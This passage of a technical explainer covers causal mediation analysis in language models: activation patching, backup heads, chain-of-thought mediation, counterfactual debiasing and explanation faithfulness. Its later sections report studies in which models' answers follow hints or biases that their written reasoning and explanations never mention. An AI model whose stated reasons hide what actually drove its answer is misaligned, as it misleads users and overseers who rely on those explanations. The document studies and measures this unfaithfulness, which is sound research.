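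Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal between rating and ranking in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black applicants had a rating advantage of 0.047 points, about half of Lukk's figure. The models tied every set of otherwise identical applications, even when only a hobby differed, so the ties were not specific to race. Unlike the earlier audits, this one allowed ties in the rankings, which may explain part of the disagreement.

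Vohra and Ravikiran checked how large a ranking penalty their null result could rule out. Before collecting extra data, they chose Lukk's 0.067 positions as the smallest penalty worth excluding. The hiring data ruled out any penalty above 0.052, but the lending and triage data were not precise enough to exclude one of 0.067. They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to test whether their analysis would detect them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero.

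The order of the applications had at least as much influence as race. Applicants at the top of the list gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the same outcome, although the difference was not significant. Rewording the instructions had an effect of −0.01 when the researchers compared the same applications. It had first seemed to create a gap of 0.32 against Black applicants, but in that part of the experiment the Black and White names were on different applications.

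## What if the mediator is inside the model or in its written reasoning?

Because the mediator Han and colleagues studied was the wording, they needed a text that nobody could write. A mediator inside the network avoids this problem. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, called activations, and revises them layer by layer. Anyone with access to the model's internals can read and overwrite these activations. To obtain the nested counterfactual Y(1, M(0)), a researcher runs the model on the changed text and inserts an activation recorded on the original text. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a researcher can replace that reasoning in a similar way.

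### Four runs of the model

Let the mediator be the activation of one component. This could be a neuron, which computes a single number, or an attention head, which controls how much the model draws on each earlier word. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original text. Record the output, Y(0, M(0)), and the activation, M(0).
2. Run it on the changed text. Record the output, Y(1, M(1)), and the activation, M(1).
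3. Run it on the changed text again, but overwrite the activation with M(0) and let everything after it recompute. The output is Y(1, M(0)).
4. Run it on the original text again, but overwrite the activation with M(1). The output is Y(0, M(1)).

The natural direct effect is the output of step 3 minus that of step 1, and the pure indirect effect is the output of step 4 minus that of step 1. With all four outputs, the researcher can also calculate the interaction. The researcher doesn't need to assume independence between worlds, because the first two steps record the exact values to insert. "Direct" now covers every route around the chosen component, including those through all the other heads and neurons.

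Interpretability researchers call this activation patching, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, treat it as another name for causal mediation analysis. They insert activations from the changed text into a run on the original text, as in step 4, but note that the opposite direction is also common. Comparing step 4 with step 1 gives the pure indirect effect, while comparing step 3 with step 2 gives the total indirect effect with its sign reversed. These effects differ in size whenever the component interacts with the rest of the network, so two patching studies can disagree about a head simply because they patched in opposite directions.

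Exhaustive patching also takes a lot of compute, since each component needs its own run. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. A faster method estimates every effect at once from the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each activation. It can miss important components when their direct effect on the output and their effect through later layers nearly cancel, because a small error in either estimate can then be larger than the total effect. In two of the worst misses, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect.

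### Gender in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues brought this method to language models in 2020, with five versions of GPT-2. Their output measure is the ratio of "he" to "she", which rose from 0.14 to 13.1 in the nurse example. They express each effect as a proportion of the original ratio:

TE = Y(1, M(1)) / Y(0, M(0)) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

NDE = Y(1, M(0)) / Y(0, M(0)) − 1

PIE = Y(0, M(1)) / Y(0, M(0)) − 1

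All three have the same denominator, so subtraction is still exact for each text. (The study calls the last quantity the natural indirect effect.)

To test neurons, the researchers combined 17 sentence openings with 169 professions, then replaced each profession with a word for the gender opposite to its stereotype. The average total effect was between 97 and 225 in the trained models and 0.12 in a model with random weights, so the bias came from training.

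The study also reports much larger effects for stereotypically female professions than for male ones, 129 against 15 in GPT-2 small. The two labels were probably switched, because an overall average of 112 implies a weight of about 85% on the larger figure, and only 29 of the 169 professions, about 17%, are on the study's list of female ones.

The attention-head experiments used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was screaming" and "was caring". Changing "she" to "he" changes which person the stereotype suggests the pronoun refers to. The average total effect was 0.25 for GPT-2 small and 1.05 for the largest version. These averages exclude sentences with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. With all sentences included, they fall to 0.12 and 0.66.

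The indirect effects were concentrated in a small share of the components. In GPT-2 small, ten of the 144 attention heads together had as large an indirect effect as all 144, and 4% of the neurons had as large an effect as all the neurons. The shorter conference version, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, also reports this but does not examine whether the effects are additive.

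### How closely the effects add up

Vig and colleagues found that, for attention heads, the natural direct effect and the pure indirect effect add up to nearly the total effect. The two add up exactly only when there is no interaction, which seems unlikely in a system as nonlinear as a language model. For every head and sentence, they plotted the total indirect effect, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), against the pure indirect effect, Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), with both divided by the original ratio. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of zero and an R² of 0.78, so a head's total indirect effect was on average about 4% larger than its pure indirect effect, although individual cases varied more.

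This is weaker evidence of additivity than it may appear. Most heads had almost no effect, and two quantities near zero are close to each other whether or not effects are additive. The total effects on these sentences were also small, and nearly any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough change.

A separate question is whether the effects of individual components add up to their joint effect. For heads they nearly did, with a difference of 0.7% to 11.3%. For neurons they did not:

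| Version of GPT-2 | Effect of changing all neurons together | Sum of the neurons' separate effects | Natural logarithm of 1 + joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 130.9 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| Small | 112.3 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Medium | 116.0 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Large | 96.9 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Extra-large | 225.2 | 2.9 | 5.4 |

Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons work synergistically. The last column, which is not in their study, suggests a simpler explanation for much of the gap. If 1,000 neurons each multiplied the ratio of "he" to "she" by 1.0047, regardless of what the others did, their separate effects of 0.0047 would add up to 4.7. Changing them all would multiply the ratio by about 109, a joint effect of 108. The neurons would not interact on a logarithmic scale. The published sums are of the same order as the logarithms, so measuring effects as ratios could account for most of the apparent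 synergy.

### The same analysis after debiasing

In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small after applying two methods meant to reduce gender bias. One trains the model on text with the gendered words swapped, and the other randomly switches off more of the network during training. They also fine-tuned models to detect toxic comments.

| Version of GPT-2 small | Total effect | Total effect after toxicity training |
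|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.87 | 0.12 |
| Swapped gender words | 2.05 | 0.12 |
| More random switching-off | 1.86 | 0.09 |

The neurons in the first two layers had the largest indirect effects and changed most. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that fine-tuning may itself reduce bias. But 0.12 is also the total effect that Vig and colleagues found in a model with random weights. The measure compares "The engineer said that" with "The woman said that", so it falls if a model no longer predicts "she" after "woman". Toxicity training may have damaged the model's ability to choose the right pronoun rather than reduced its stereotypes. The original model's 2.87 is also far below the 112 in the earlier study of the same model, perhaps because Jeoung and Diesner used only four sentence openings. Averages of ratios can depend heavily on a few sentences with very low starting values.

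### When other components compensate

A head can be important and still have a small indirect effect, because later components may compensate when its activation changes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, where three heads help to produce "Mary" after the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The logit for "Mary" is 2.57 higher than the logit for "John", and removing the three heads changes this difference by only 0.28 because eight backup heads take over. The damage from removing the three heads and their backups together is 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects.

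With two components, a and b, the interaction is

I(a, b) = effect of removing both − effect of removing a − effect of removing b

Suppose that removing a main head lowers the preference by 0.3, removing its backup lowers it by 0.1, and removing both lowers it by 1.0. The interaction is the extra 0.6. Once the main head is gone, removing the backup lowers the preference by 0.7, the original 0.1 plus the interaction. Gong and colleagues prove that, in general, removing a group of components changes another component's effect by the sum of all its interactions with members of that group, including interactions among three or more components.

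They also prove that a dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact model, so they search for backups by ranking heads on how much each head's effect grows after the main heads are removed. This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the response depended on which heads were removed.

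The decomposition is still correct, because a head's indirect effect includes, by definition, whatever later components do in response. But a small indirect effect doesn't show that a head is unimportant, and effects measured one head at a time can't be validly added up.

Researchers still disagree about whether a backup is dormant until it is needed or already opposes the main signal in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues argue for the second view, using evidence from a nested counterfactual. They weakened or reversed the true-or-false signal, then replaced a later neuron's activation in the altered model and measured that neuron's contribution.

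The contribution depended strongly on the earlier signal, so the two interacted. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B went from lowering the correct verdict's score by 5.7 to raising it by 8.7 as they weakened and then reversed the signal. On the name task in GPT-2 small, their intervention could reach ten heads. Seven of them followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the signal in the intact model.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that both mechanisms exist. The study compared removing retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in a text, with blocking only their direct input to selected later heads. Heads that normally suppress the retrieved word contributed more when they lost that input, as expected if they were already opposing the retrieval heads. Backup heads contributed more after full removal but not when only the direct input was blocked, so they seem to respond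 to wider changes in the network. A researcher therefore cannot predict how the rest of a model will compensate by studying one direct connection.

### Written reasoning as the mediator

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, an input attribute can influence the answer through that text or directly. A hiring model might write a harsher assessment of a woman's résumé than of a man's, then score her based on it. It might also write the same assessment for both applicants and still give the woman a lower score. To measure the direct effect, a researcher pairs the woman's résumé with the assessment the model wrote for the man's and asks only for the score.

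Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use this design with multiple-choice questions. The attribute is a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. The researchers pick that option at random from those the model did not choose without the hint. The table shows the four possible combinations with invented probabilities:

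| Question | Reasoning text | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without hint | Written without hint | 0.10 |
| With hint | Written without hint | 0.25 |
| Without hint | Written with hint | 0.60 |
| With hint | Written with hint | 0.90 |

The natural direct effect is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, and the pure indirect effect is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. The total effect is 0.80, so the interaction is 0.15. Zaman and Srivastava report the direct and indirect effects but not the interaction, so readers cannot tell from their results what share of the total passes through the reasoning.

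Reasoning that never mentions the hint still affected the models' answers. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect on the hinted answer was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The relative size of the direct and indirect effects varied by model. The direct effect was larger on two of the three sets for Gemma 3 4B, while the indirect effect was larger on two for Llama 3 8B.

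Which effect was larger also depended on the kind of hint. The direct effect was usually larger when the answer appeared in the prompt's metadata, while the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the right options in the worked examples and the suggested option in the question. In Qwen3-32B, a larger model trained to reason, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, so the reasoning written under the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

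An automated judge decided whether each reasoning text mentioned the hint, but it was unreliable. Only 36% of the texts it flagged mentioned the hint, and it found only 31% of the texts that did. Some of the measured indirect effect may therefore come from reasoning that repeats the hint, where the model could read it.

### Editing the reasoning

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) keeps the input fixed and edits the reasoning. It uses tasks where a simple rule determines the right answer from the reasoning. In one, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking each item on a checklist as true or false, and the grade is the number of true items. In a published example, Qwen3-8B marks seven items true and gives a 7. The researchers change one of these items to false, replace the model's checklist with the edited one, and ask the model to complete the grade.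 The model gives a 6, so its answer followed the edit.

They tested twelve models with 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters, with any built-in reasoning mode switched off. They introduced an error into the model's reasoning if it was right and corrected it if it was wrong. The table averages their published results over the twelve models. An answer is consistent if the reasoning implies it, even if the reasoning is wrong.

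| Task | Reasoning that the researchers edit | Consistent before the edit | Consistent after the edit | Consistent both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Checklist | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking factual claims | Answers to sub-questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking statements against a table | Database-style query | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | Line-by-line trace of the variables | 46% | 30% | 23% |

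Somov and colleagues focus on the gap between the first and last percentages, which is 7 points for the table task and 18 to 24 for the others. They interpret it as a sign that models appear to follow their reasoning but do not rely on it. However, part of the gap would appear even if models did rely on it, because the last percentage counts only cases that are consistent both before and after the edit. Suppose a model always used the checklist but miscounted at random 30% of the time. It would be consistent in 70% of cases before the edit, 70% after it and 49% both times, so its gap would be 21 points even though it never ignored an edit.

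The drop in consistency after the edit is more informative, and it is largest where a model can find the answer without the reasoning. Qwen3-235B was consistent with its program traces 74% of the time before the edit and 17% after it, evidently because it could calculate the output from the program, which was still in the prompt. For chemistry grades, where models need the checklist to arrive at a score, its consistency was 83% both before and after.

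A second experiment was designed to test whether the models miscounted or ignored the edit. Eight models passed their reasoning to an external tool, which applied the rule and returned the answer. The gap fell below 3 points in most cases, but was still 26 points for Gemma 2 2B on chemistry grades. Somov and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly failed at the calculation, but that on program traces, capable models had bypassed the reasoning. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because the tool both does the calculation and prevents the model from answering directly from the input. It does show that most of the models could copy an edited text accurately.

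Telling the models to trust the edited reasoning had mixed results. For Qwen3-8B, the strongest instruction raised the share of cases that were consistent both times from 52% to 63% on chemistry grades but lowered it from 31% to 21% on factual claims. Training on examples of following the edits worked better for grades, at 73%, but left factual claims at 29%.

Models also followed introduced errors more often than corrections. This may partly be because the researchers could make corrections only where a model had already gone wrong, and those questions were probably harder. In their published example of a correction, the model's grade changes from 6 to the correct 2. They describe the original 6 as consistent with its checklist, but that checklist has only four items marked true.

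### What an edited reasoning text can establish

If the answer changes with the edited text, then the text can influence the answer. Measuring how much of an input attribute's influence normally passes through the text would also require M(1), the reasoning the model would write if the attribute changed. Somov and colleagues insert reasoning they edited themselves and never change the input, so they measure only the mediator's effect on the output, which is one part of an indirect effect. A hiring model's decision might change with every edit to its written assessment, but if the model writes identical assessments for men and women, gender has no indirect effect through the assessment.

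If the model's answer doesn't change after the edit, the input has outweighed the text in a conflict that the researcher created. A model that ordinarily relies on its checklist could reasonably overrule a false one, because the student's answer is still in the input and may plainly contradict it. Before the edit, the input and the reasoning usually support the same answer, so a model answer consistent with both doesn't reveal which one the model used.

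To test the direct effect of an input attribute, the researcher would reverse the design by changing the attribute, for example replacing a man's name with a woman's, and keeping the original checklist. Any change in the grade would then be a direct effect, as long as the checklist still plausibly describes the new input. If the checklist names the man or calls him "he", it carries the old value of the attribute into the new prompt, so the researcher has to remove those words first.

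## Can a direct effect be removed from a model's predictions?

Researchers can also use the subtraction to change a model's answers. If they can calculate how much an unwanted path adds to each possible answer's score, they can subtract that amount and choose the answer with the highest remaining score. Niu and colleagues did this for visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers questions about pictures.

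Visual question answering (VQA) models often guess from the question alone. On an early dataset, answering "yes" to every question of the form "Do you see a…" was right about 90% of the time. A model that learns such patterns may answer "yellow" when asked the colour of green bananas in a picture. But the question also helps legitimately, since "What color…" rules out every answer that isn't a colour. Niu and colleagues wanted to remove the influence of the learned patterns while still letting the question narrow the possible answers.

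### The graph and the formula

In the simpler of their two causal graphs, the question affects the answer directly and through a mediator K, which combines the question with the picture. (The other graph adds a direct arrow from the picture to the answer.) Let q be the question, k the value of K for this question and picture, and k* the value K would have if the model had received neither. Z(q, k) is the score an answer gets in the full prediction, and Z(q, k*) is its score in the question-only prediction. Subtracting the direct effect of the question from the total effect leaves the total indirect effect:

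TIE = Z(q, k) − Z(q, k*)

An ordinary model picks the answer with the highest Z(q, k). The method, called CF-VQA, picks the answer with the highest TIE.

To obtain these scores, Niu and colleagues train an existing VQA model together with a second network that sees only the question. For each answer, let u be the question network's score and s the VQA model's score. One of their two ways of combining the scores is

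Z(q, k) = log σ(u + s)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For the question-only prediction, they replace s with a constant c that is the same for every answer:

Z(q, k*) = log σ(u + c)

Suppose the question is "What color are the bananas?", the picture shows green ones, and c is 1. With invented scores, the calculation is:

| Answer | u | s | Full prediction | Question-only prediction | TIE |
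|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 3 | 0.5 | −0.030 | −0.018 | −0.012 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | −0.127 | −0.313 | +0.186 |

The full prediction favours "yellow", but the subtraction reverses the choice.

### Why the combining formula matters

If the combined score were u + s, the TIE would be (u + s) − (u + c) = s − c. Since c is the same for every answer, the model would choose the answer with the highest s, and the subtraction would only delete the question network. Two earlier methods, RUBi and Learned-Mixin, train with a question network and discard it before testing, which Niu and colleagues show is equivalent to using the pure indirect effect.

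The total and pure indirect effects differ only by the interaction, which the researchers create when they choose the combining formula. Any advantage of subtracting the direct effect over discarding it therefore comes from this interaction.

With the log σ formula, this interaction can disadvantage answers that the question makes likely. If "yellow" and "green" both had an s of 2, their TIEs would be 0.011 and 0.186, so "green" would rank higher even though the VQA model scored them equally. This happens because log σ levels off as it approaches zero, and the question alone already brings "yellow" close to zero, so the picture can add little.

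### What stands in for a missing input

A network needs some input to produce a score, so the researcher has to decide how to represent a missing question and picture. Niu and colleagues assume that a model with no information would guess every answer with equal probability, so they give c the same value for every answer. During training, they adjust c to bring the question-only probabilities close to the full ones.

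The value of c can decide the answer. This table uses the same question scores, and swaps the two values of s when the picture shows yellow bananas:

| Bananas in the picture | c | TIE for "yellow" | TIE for "green" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1 | −0.012 | +0.186 | Green |
| Yellow | 1 | +0.011 | −0.161 | Yellow |
| Yellow | 0 | +0.042 | +0.219 | Green |

In the last row, the subtraction overcorrects and turns a right answer into a wrong one.

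A very high c leaves the bias in place because it brings every question-only score close to zero, so there is almost nothing to subtract. Niu and colleagues argue that a very low c also leaves the bias in place, but it strongly penalises "yellow" instead. At c = −10, the question-only scores are about −7 for "yellow" and −10 for "green", so subtracting them lowers "yellow" by about 3 relative to "green".

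They also tried two other stand-ins, the answer frequencies in the training data and a separate learned constant for each answer. With the log σ formula and a VQA model called S-MRL, accuracy was 55.1% with the single constant, 38.1% with the training frequencies and 27.5% with separate constants, compared with 38.5% for the unmodified model. The single constant was therefore the most useful stand-in for this test, but accuracy cannot establish which one correctly represents a missing input.

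### Results on a test with reversed answers

Niu and colleagues tested the method mainly on VQA-CP, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. These are their results, now mostly of historical interest, for a widely used model called UpDn:

| Version | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7% | 43.2% | 12.5% | 41.7% |
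| Trained with extra networks, tested without them | 47.3% | 72.3% | 12.5% | 43.7% |
| Trained with extra networks, tested with subtraction | 53.6% | 91.2% | 13.0% | 45.0% |

The second row is a control, and it shows that 9.6 of the total gain of 15.9 percentage points came from the training and 6.3 from the subtraction. The subtraction also raised RUBi's accuracy from 47.1% to 54.7%. On VQA v2, a dataset with more balanced answers, CF-VQA did not lower UpDn's accuracy but lowered S-MRL's from 63.1% to 60.9%. The strongest version of Learned-Mixin scored 52.0% on VQA-CP but only 56.4% on VQA v2, about 7 points below the ordinary version.

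Most of CF-VQA's gain came from yes/no questions, where a high score on VQA-CP proves little. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in training. They ignored the picture and guessed at random, giving more weight to answers that were rarer in training for that type of question. This scored 83% on yes/no questions and 49% on number questions, better than any published method in their comparison, but close to zero on other questions.

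They recommend concentrating on the "other" questions. They also recommend testing the same trained model on held-out questions with the original answer frequencies, where their inverted guesses scored only 24% overall. Niu and colleagues ran this second test. UpDn with the log σ formula scored 63.1%, close to the 64.7% that Teney and colleagues had measured for the ordinary model, so CF-VQA clearly does more than invert the frequencies. (The published table labels this row as a different version, but its other figures identify it.)

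On yes/no questions, however, the same version scored 75.8% with the original answer frequencies and 91.2% with the reversed ones. A model that had stopped relying on answer frequencies should do about equally well on both. The difference suggests that the subtraction partly reverses the old bias, as expected from the log σ formula. With the other combining formula, which multiplies the scores after applying σ, the model scored 79.1% and 74.8%.

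### A shortcut that the researchers trained

The question network relies on a shortcut because researchers trained it to answer without a picture. Its direct effect exists in the combined system but does not measure how much the original VQA model relied on the question. The VQA model inside the combined system also takes the question as input, so it may have a shortcut of its own. The subtraction would leave that shortcut in place because it would be part of k. Joint training may weaken the shortcut, because the VQA model gains less from learning what the question network already supplies.

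In *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to toxic language detection. Classifiers often flag harmless tweets for containing swear words or words such as "gay". The researchers trained one branch on the suspect words alone, one on the sentence and one on both. They then subtracted the word-only prediction, which they calculated by replacing the other two branches with constants. The table gives results for RoBERTa-base, a small language model. The F1 score is higher when a classifier finds more of the toxic texts and flags fewer harmless ones.

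| Version | F1, tweets | False positives, tweets with non-offensive identity terms | F1, a different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.7 | 8.4% | 81.8 |
| Full method | 91.9 | 2.9% | 86.1 |
| Without the sentence branch | 91.9 | 3.0% | 84.2 |
| Without the sentence and word branches | 91.8 | 7.6% | 82.2 |

The last two rows are good evidence that the word branch matters, since removing it more than doubled the false positives. But an earlier method, InvRat, had already reduced them to 3.4% with almost the same accuracy. When Lu and colleagues applied their method to a larger model trained on filtered data, false positives on these tweets fell from 8.2% to 3.8%, but F1 also fell, from 90.2 to 86.4, so the model must have missed more of the toxic tweets.

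The word branch can only capture shortcuts that someone has listed. Lu and colleagues took their words from a published lexicon, and they acknowledge that a classifier may have learned to rely on other words.

Stance detection, the task of deciding whether a tweet supports or opposes a target such as Hillary Clinton, offers a test that does not depend on reversed answer frequencies. Yuan, Zhao and Qin (2022), in *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning*, found that a BERT model scored 67.8 without seeing the target and 69.2 with it, so it was mostly judging the tweet alone. They subtracted the prediction of a tweet-only branch and tested the result on tweets about Donald Trump, who was not a target in the training data. The score rose from 28.1 to 37.2, and to 40.8 when they also trained the tweet-only branch to discard information useful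 for identifying the target or detecting whether the tweet takes a stance.

This suggests that the system made better use of the target. However, the ablation varies only the extra training of the tweet-only branch, so it doesn't separate the benefit of subtraction from the benefit of adding the branch. The method also failed when the researchers negated the targets, scoring 18.0 against 17.4 for BERT.

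### Subtracting only part of the effect

The identity requires subtracting the whole direct effect, but later methods often subtract only a fraction of it. Dong, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Debiasing for Generating Factually Consistent Text Summaries*, wanted to stop a model from adding facts that were not in the news article it was summarizing. At each word, they masked the parts of the article that the model was drawing on most and recalculated the probabilities. They then subtracted a small share of these probabilities and a small share of the probabilities produced by a second decoder, which was trained to rely on the less important parts.

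On XSum, a collection of news articles, both weights were at most 0.15. Human judges found the new summaries more consistent with the article in 29% of comparisons and less consistent in 9%. Overlap with the reference summaries fell from 39.1 to 37.2. Larger weights eventually also made the summaries less factual, so full subtraction would probably have done harm here.

Wu, Huang and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, applied a similar correction to multimodal language models, which take both text and images. For each input, they made one version with only the incidental text and another with only the incidental parts of the image. If p₀, pₜ and pᵢ are the model's probabilities for the original, the text-only version and the image-only version, the corrected score is

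p₀ − αpᵢ − βpₜ

They chose the weights α and β, each between 0 and 1, to maximise F1 on a validation set. The table compares this correction with the fine-tuned models alone and with a fuller system that also trains specialised models and chooses among them for each input:

| Model and task | Measure | Fine-tuned model | With subtraction | Fuller system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, sarcasm | Accuracy | 86.7% | 87.7% | 88.4% |
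| InternVL2.5, sarcasm | Accuracy | 85.8% | 86.3% | 86.8% |
| Qwen2-VL, sentiment | Accuracy | 69.8% | 71.5% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2-VL, sentiment | Macro-F1 | 61.2 | 60.7 | 62.4 |

The gains from subtraction are small, and macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, fell slightly for Qwen2-VL. The correction requires three runs of the model for each prediction. Qwen2-VL scored 88.1% on sarcasm when trained on the incidental versions without subtraction, which takes only one run per prediction. Wu and colleagues caution that a linear correction may not fully remove biases that interact with meaning in nonlinear ways.

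With tuned weights, subtraction could also raise accuracy without removing any shortcut. If the incidental inputs produce much the same probabilities every time, subtracting those probabilities only makes some answers harder to choose.

### Would a constant do as well?

Researchers have tested this possibility for contrastive decoding, a related method that aims to stop multimodal models from reporting objects that are not in a picture. One version, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), runs the model on the original picture and on a noisy copy. In its usual form, it adds the difference between the two scores to the original score:

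New score = original score + (original score − score with noisy picture)

Contrastive decoding uses a noisy picture in place of the missing input and subtracts the scores it produces from those for the original picture. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found that the noisy picture made the model LLaVA-v1.5-7B answer "no" more often, so subtracting its scores pushed the final answers toward "yes". They compared accuracy on two tests in which half the correct answers were "yes". Accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6% on the test where the model had said "yes" too rarely, and fell from 80.9% to 78.0% on the test where it had said "yes" too often. Telling the model to answer "yes" if possible produced gains similar to those from contrastive decoding.

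Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* that, on questions the model had answered "yes", VCD raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 3.32 when the object was absent and 3.60 when it was present. The run on the noisy picture still contained much of the information about whether the object was there, so subtracting that run largely cancelled the information.

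Replacing the correction with one constant for all 9,000 questions raised accuracy from the unmodified model's 85.5% to 86.9%, which was higher than all three contrastive methods. The best constant was picked after the accuracies were known, which gives it some advantage. Even so, a constant contains no information about any picture, so a gain of this size is not evidence that a method has removed a shortcut.

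Not every contrastive method fails in this way. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction favours a real object over an imagined one only if the difference between the two runs is larger for the real object. In the paper's yes-or-no test, the AvisC method raised the share of present objects that the model recognised from 74.4% to 76.0%, and lowered the share of absent objects that it reported from 8.1% to 7.0%. SID, another method, raised both shares, to 78.3% and 8.9%. SID still had the higher overall accuracy, 84.7% against 84.5%, so accuracy alone would rank it above AvisC, even though only AvisC reduced both kinds of error.

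## When should one report the direct effect and when the total effect?

Niu and colleagues had to decide that the influence of the question alone was unwanted before they could subtract that direct effect from a model's predictions. A researcher who only wants to report an effect must also choose between the direct and total effects of an attribute, because they can differ in size and even in sign. Neither is the one true effect, so the right choice depends on what the reader wants to know.

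### Explaining an answer

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 runs, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. With the genders swapped and the rest of the text unchanged, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, character and skills, but never gender.

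An explanation is unfaithful if it misrepresents what influenced the model's answer. To measure faithfulness, the researchers needed to estimate the effect of every concept in a question, such as the candidates' genders or ages. They chose direct effects because they expect an explanation to mention the concepts that directly influenced the answer, not those that influenced it only through other concepts. For example, if older candidates have more experience and the model's answer depends directly only on experience, a faithful explanation mentions experience but not age.

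For a question x and a concept C, they define

Concept effect = average over alternative values c′ of KL(answers to x with C changed to c′, answers to x)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers. All the other concepts keep their original values, as do the style and syntax, so each comparison uses the same pair of texts as a natural direct effect. A divergence is unsuitable for subtraction, but it is enough for comparing the sizes of influences. The researchers also record how often the model's explanations cite each concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question.

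Toker and colleagues instead judge explanations against total effects. In their CV dataset, gender affects an applicant's true grade only through concepts such as education and work experience, so its direct effect on the grade is zero. Its total effect is 0.369, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the grades. If a model had learned the dataset's equations perfectly and its explanations never mentioned gender, those explanations would be faithful by the standard of Matton and colleagues but would miss a real influence by the standard of Toker and colleagues. An applicant who asks why a résumé received its score needs the direct effects, while someone who asks how the score would have differed if the applicant had lived as a man needs the total effect.

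### Estimating many small effects

Matton and colleagues used 30 questions from each of two datasets, one designed to reveal social bias and one taken from medical licensing exams. They had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question, group them into categories, and rewrite the question with one concept replaced or removed. The model being tested then answered every version 50 times.

Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of a distribution, so the researchers pooled information across questions with a hierarchical model. For each possible answer y, they fitted

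log(P(y) / P(reference answer)) = α + β × I

where I is 0 for the original question and 1 for the edited one, so β is the effect of the edit. They assumed that the values of β within a category, such as identity, come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a shared spread. If edits to identity often change the answers a lot, the estimated spread is wide and a large β on another question is credible. If edits to the location rarely matter, the model treats an apparently large β as mostly noise and shrinks it toward zero. The mean is zero because the same kind of edit may favour either person, depending on the question. They pooled the correlations in a similar way, since a question with three or four concepts gives an unreliable correlation by itself.

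The table gives the average faithfulness of three models, none newer than 2024, with 90% credible intervals:

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model scored highest on both datasets, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. The effects of individual concepts are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale, the low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the model has to say who is incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, explaining that the behaviour was ambiguous. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their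 wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the question left out their wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training that makes models avoid judgements when a question mentions social groups. GPT-3.5 instead showed a bias that its explanations didn't mention, as it was more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent when he was the rich one.

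In a medical question about a 19-year-old with anorexia, Claude's explanations always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, and never cited the fact that she was alert and oriented, which had an effect of 0.32. Removing that fact changed Claude's preferred treatment from cognitive-behavioural therapy to in-patient psychiatric care.

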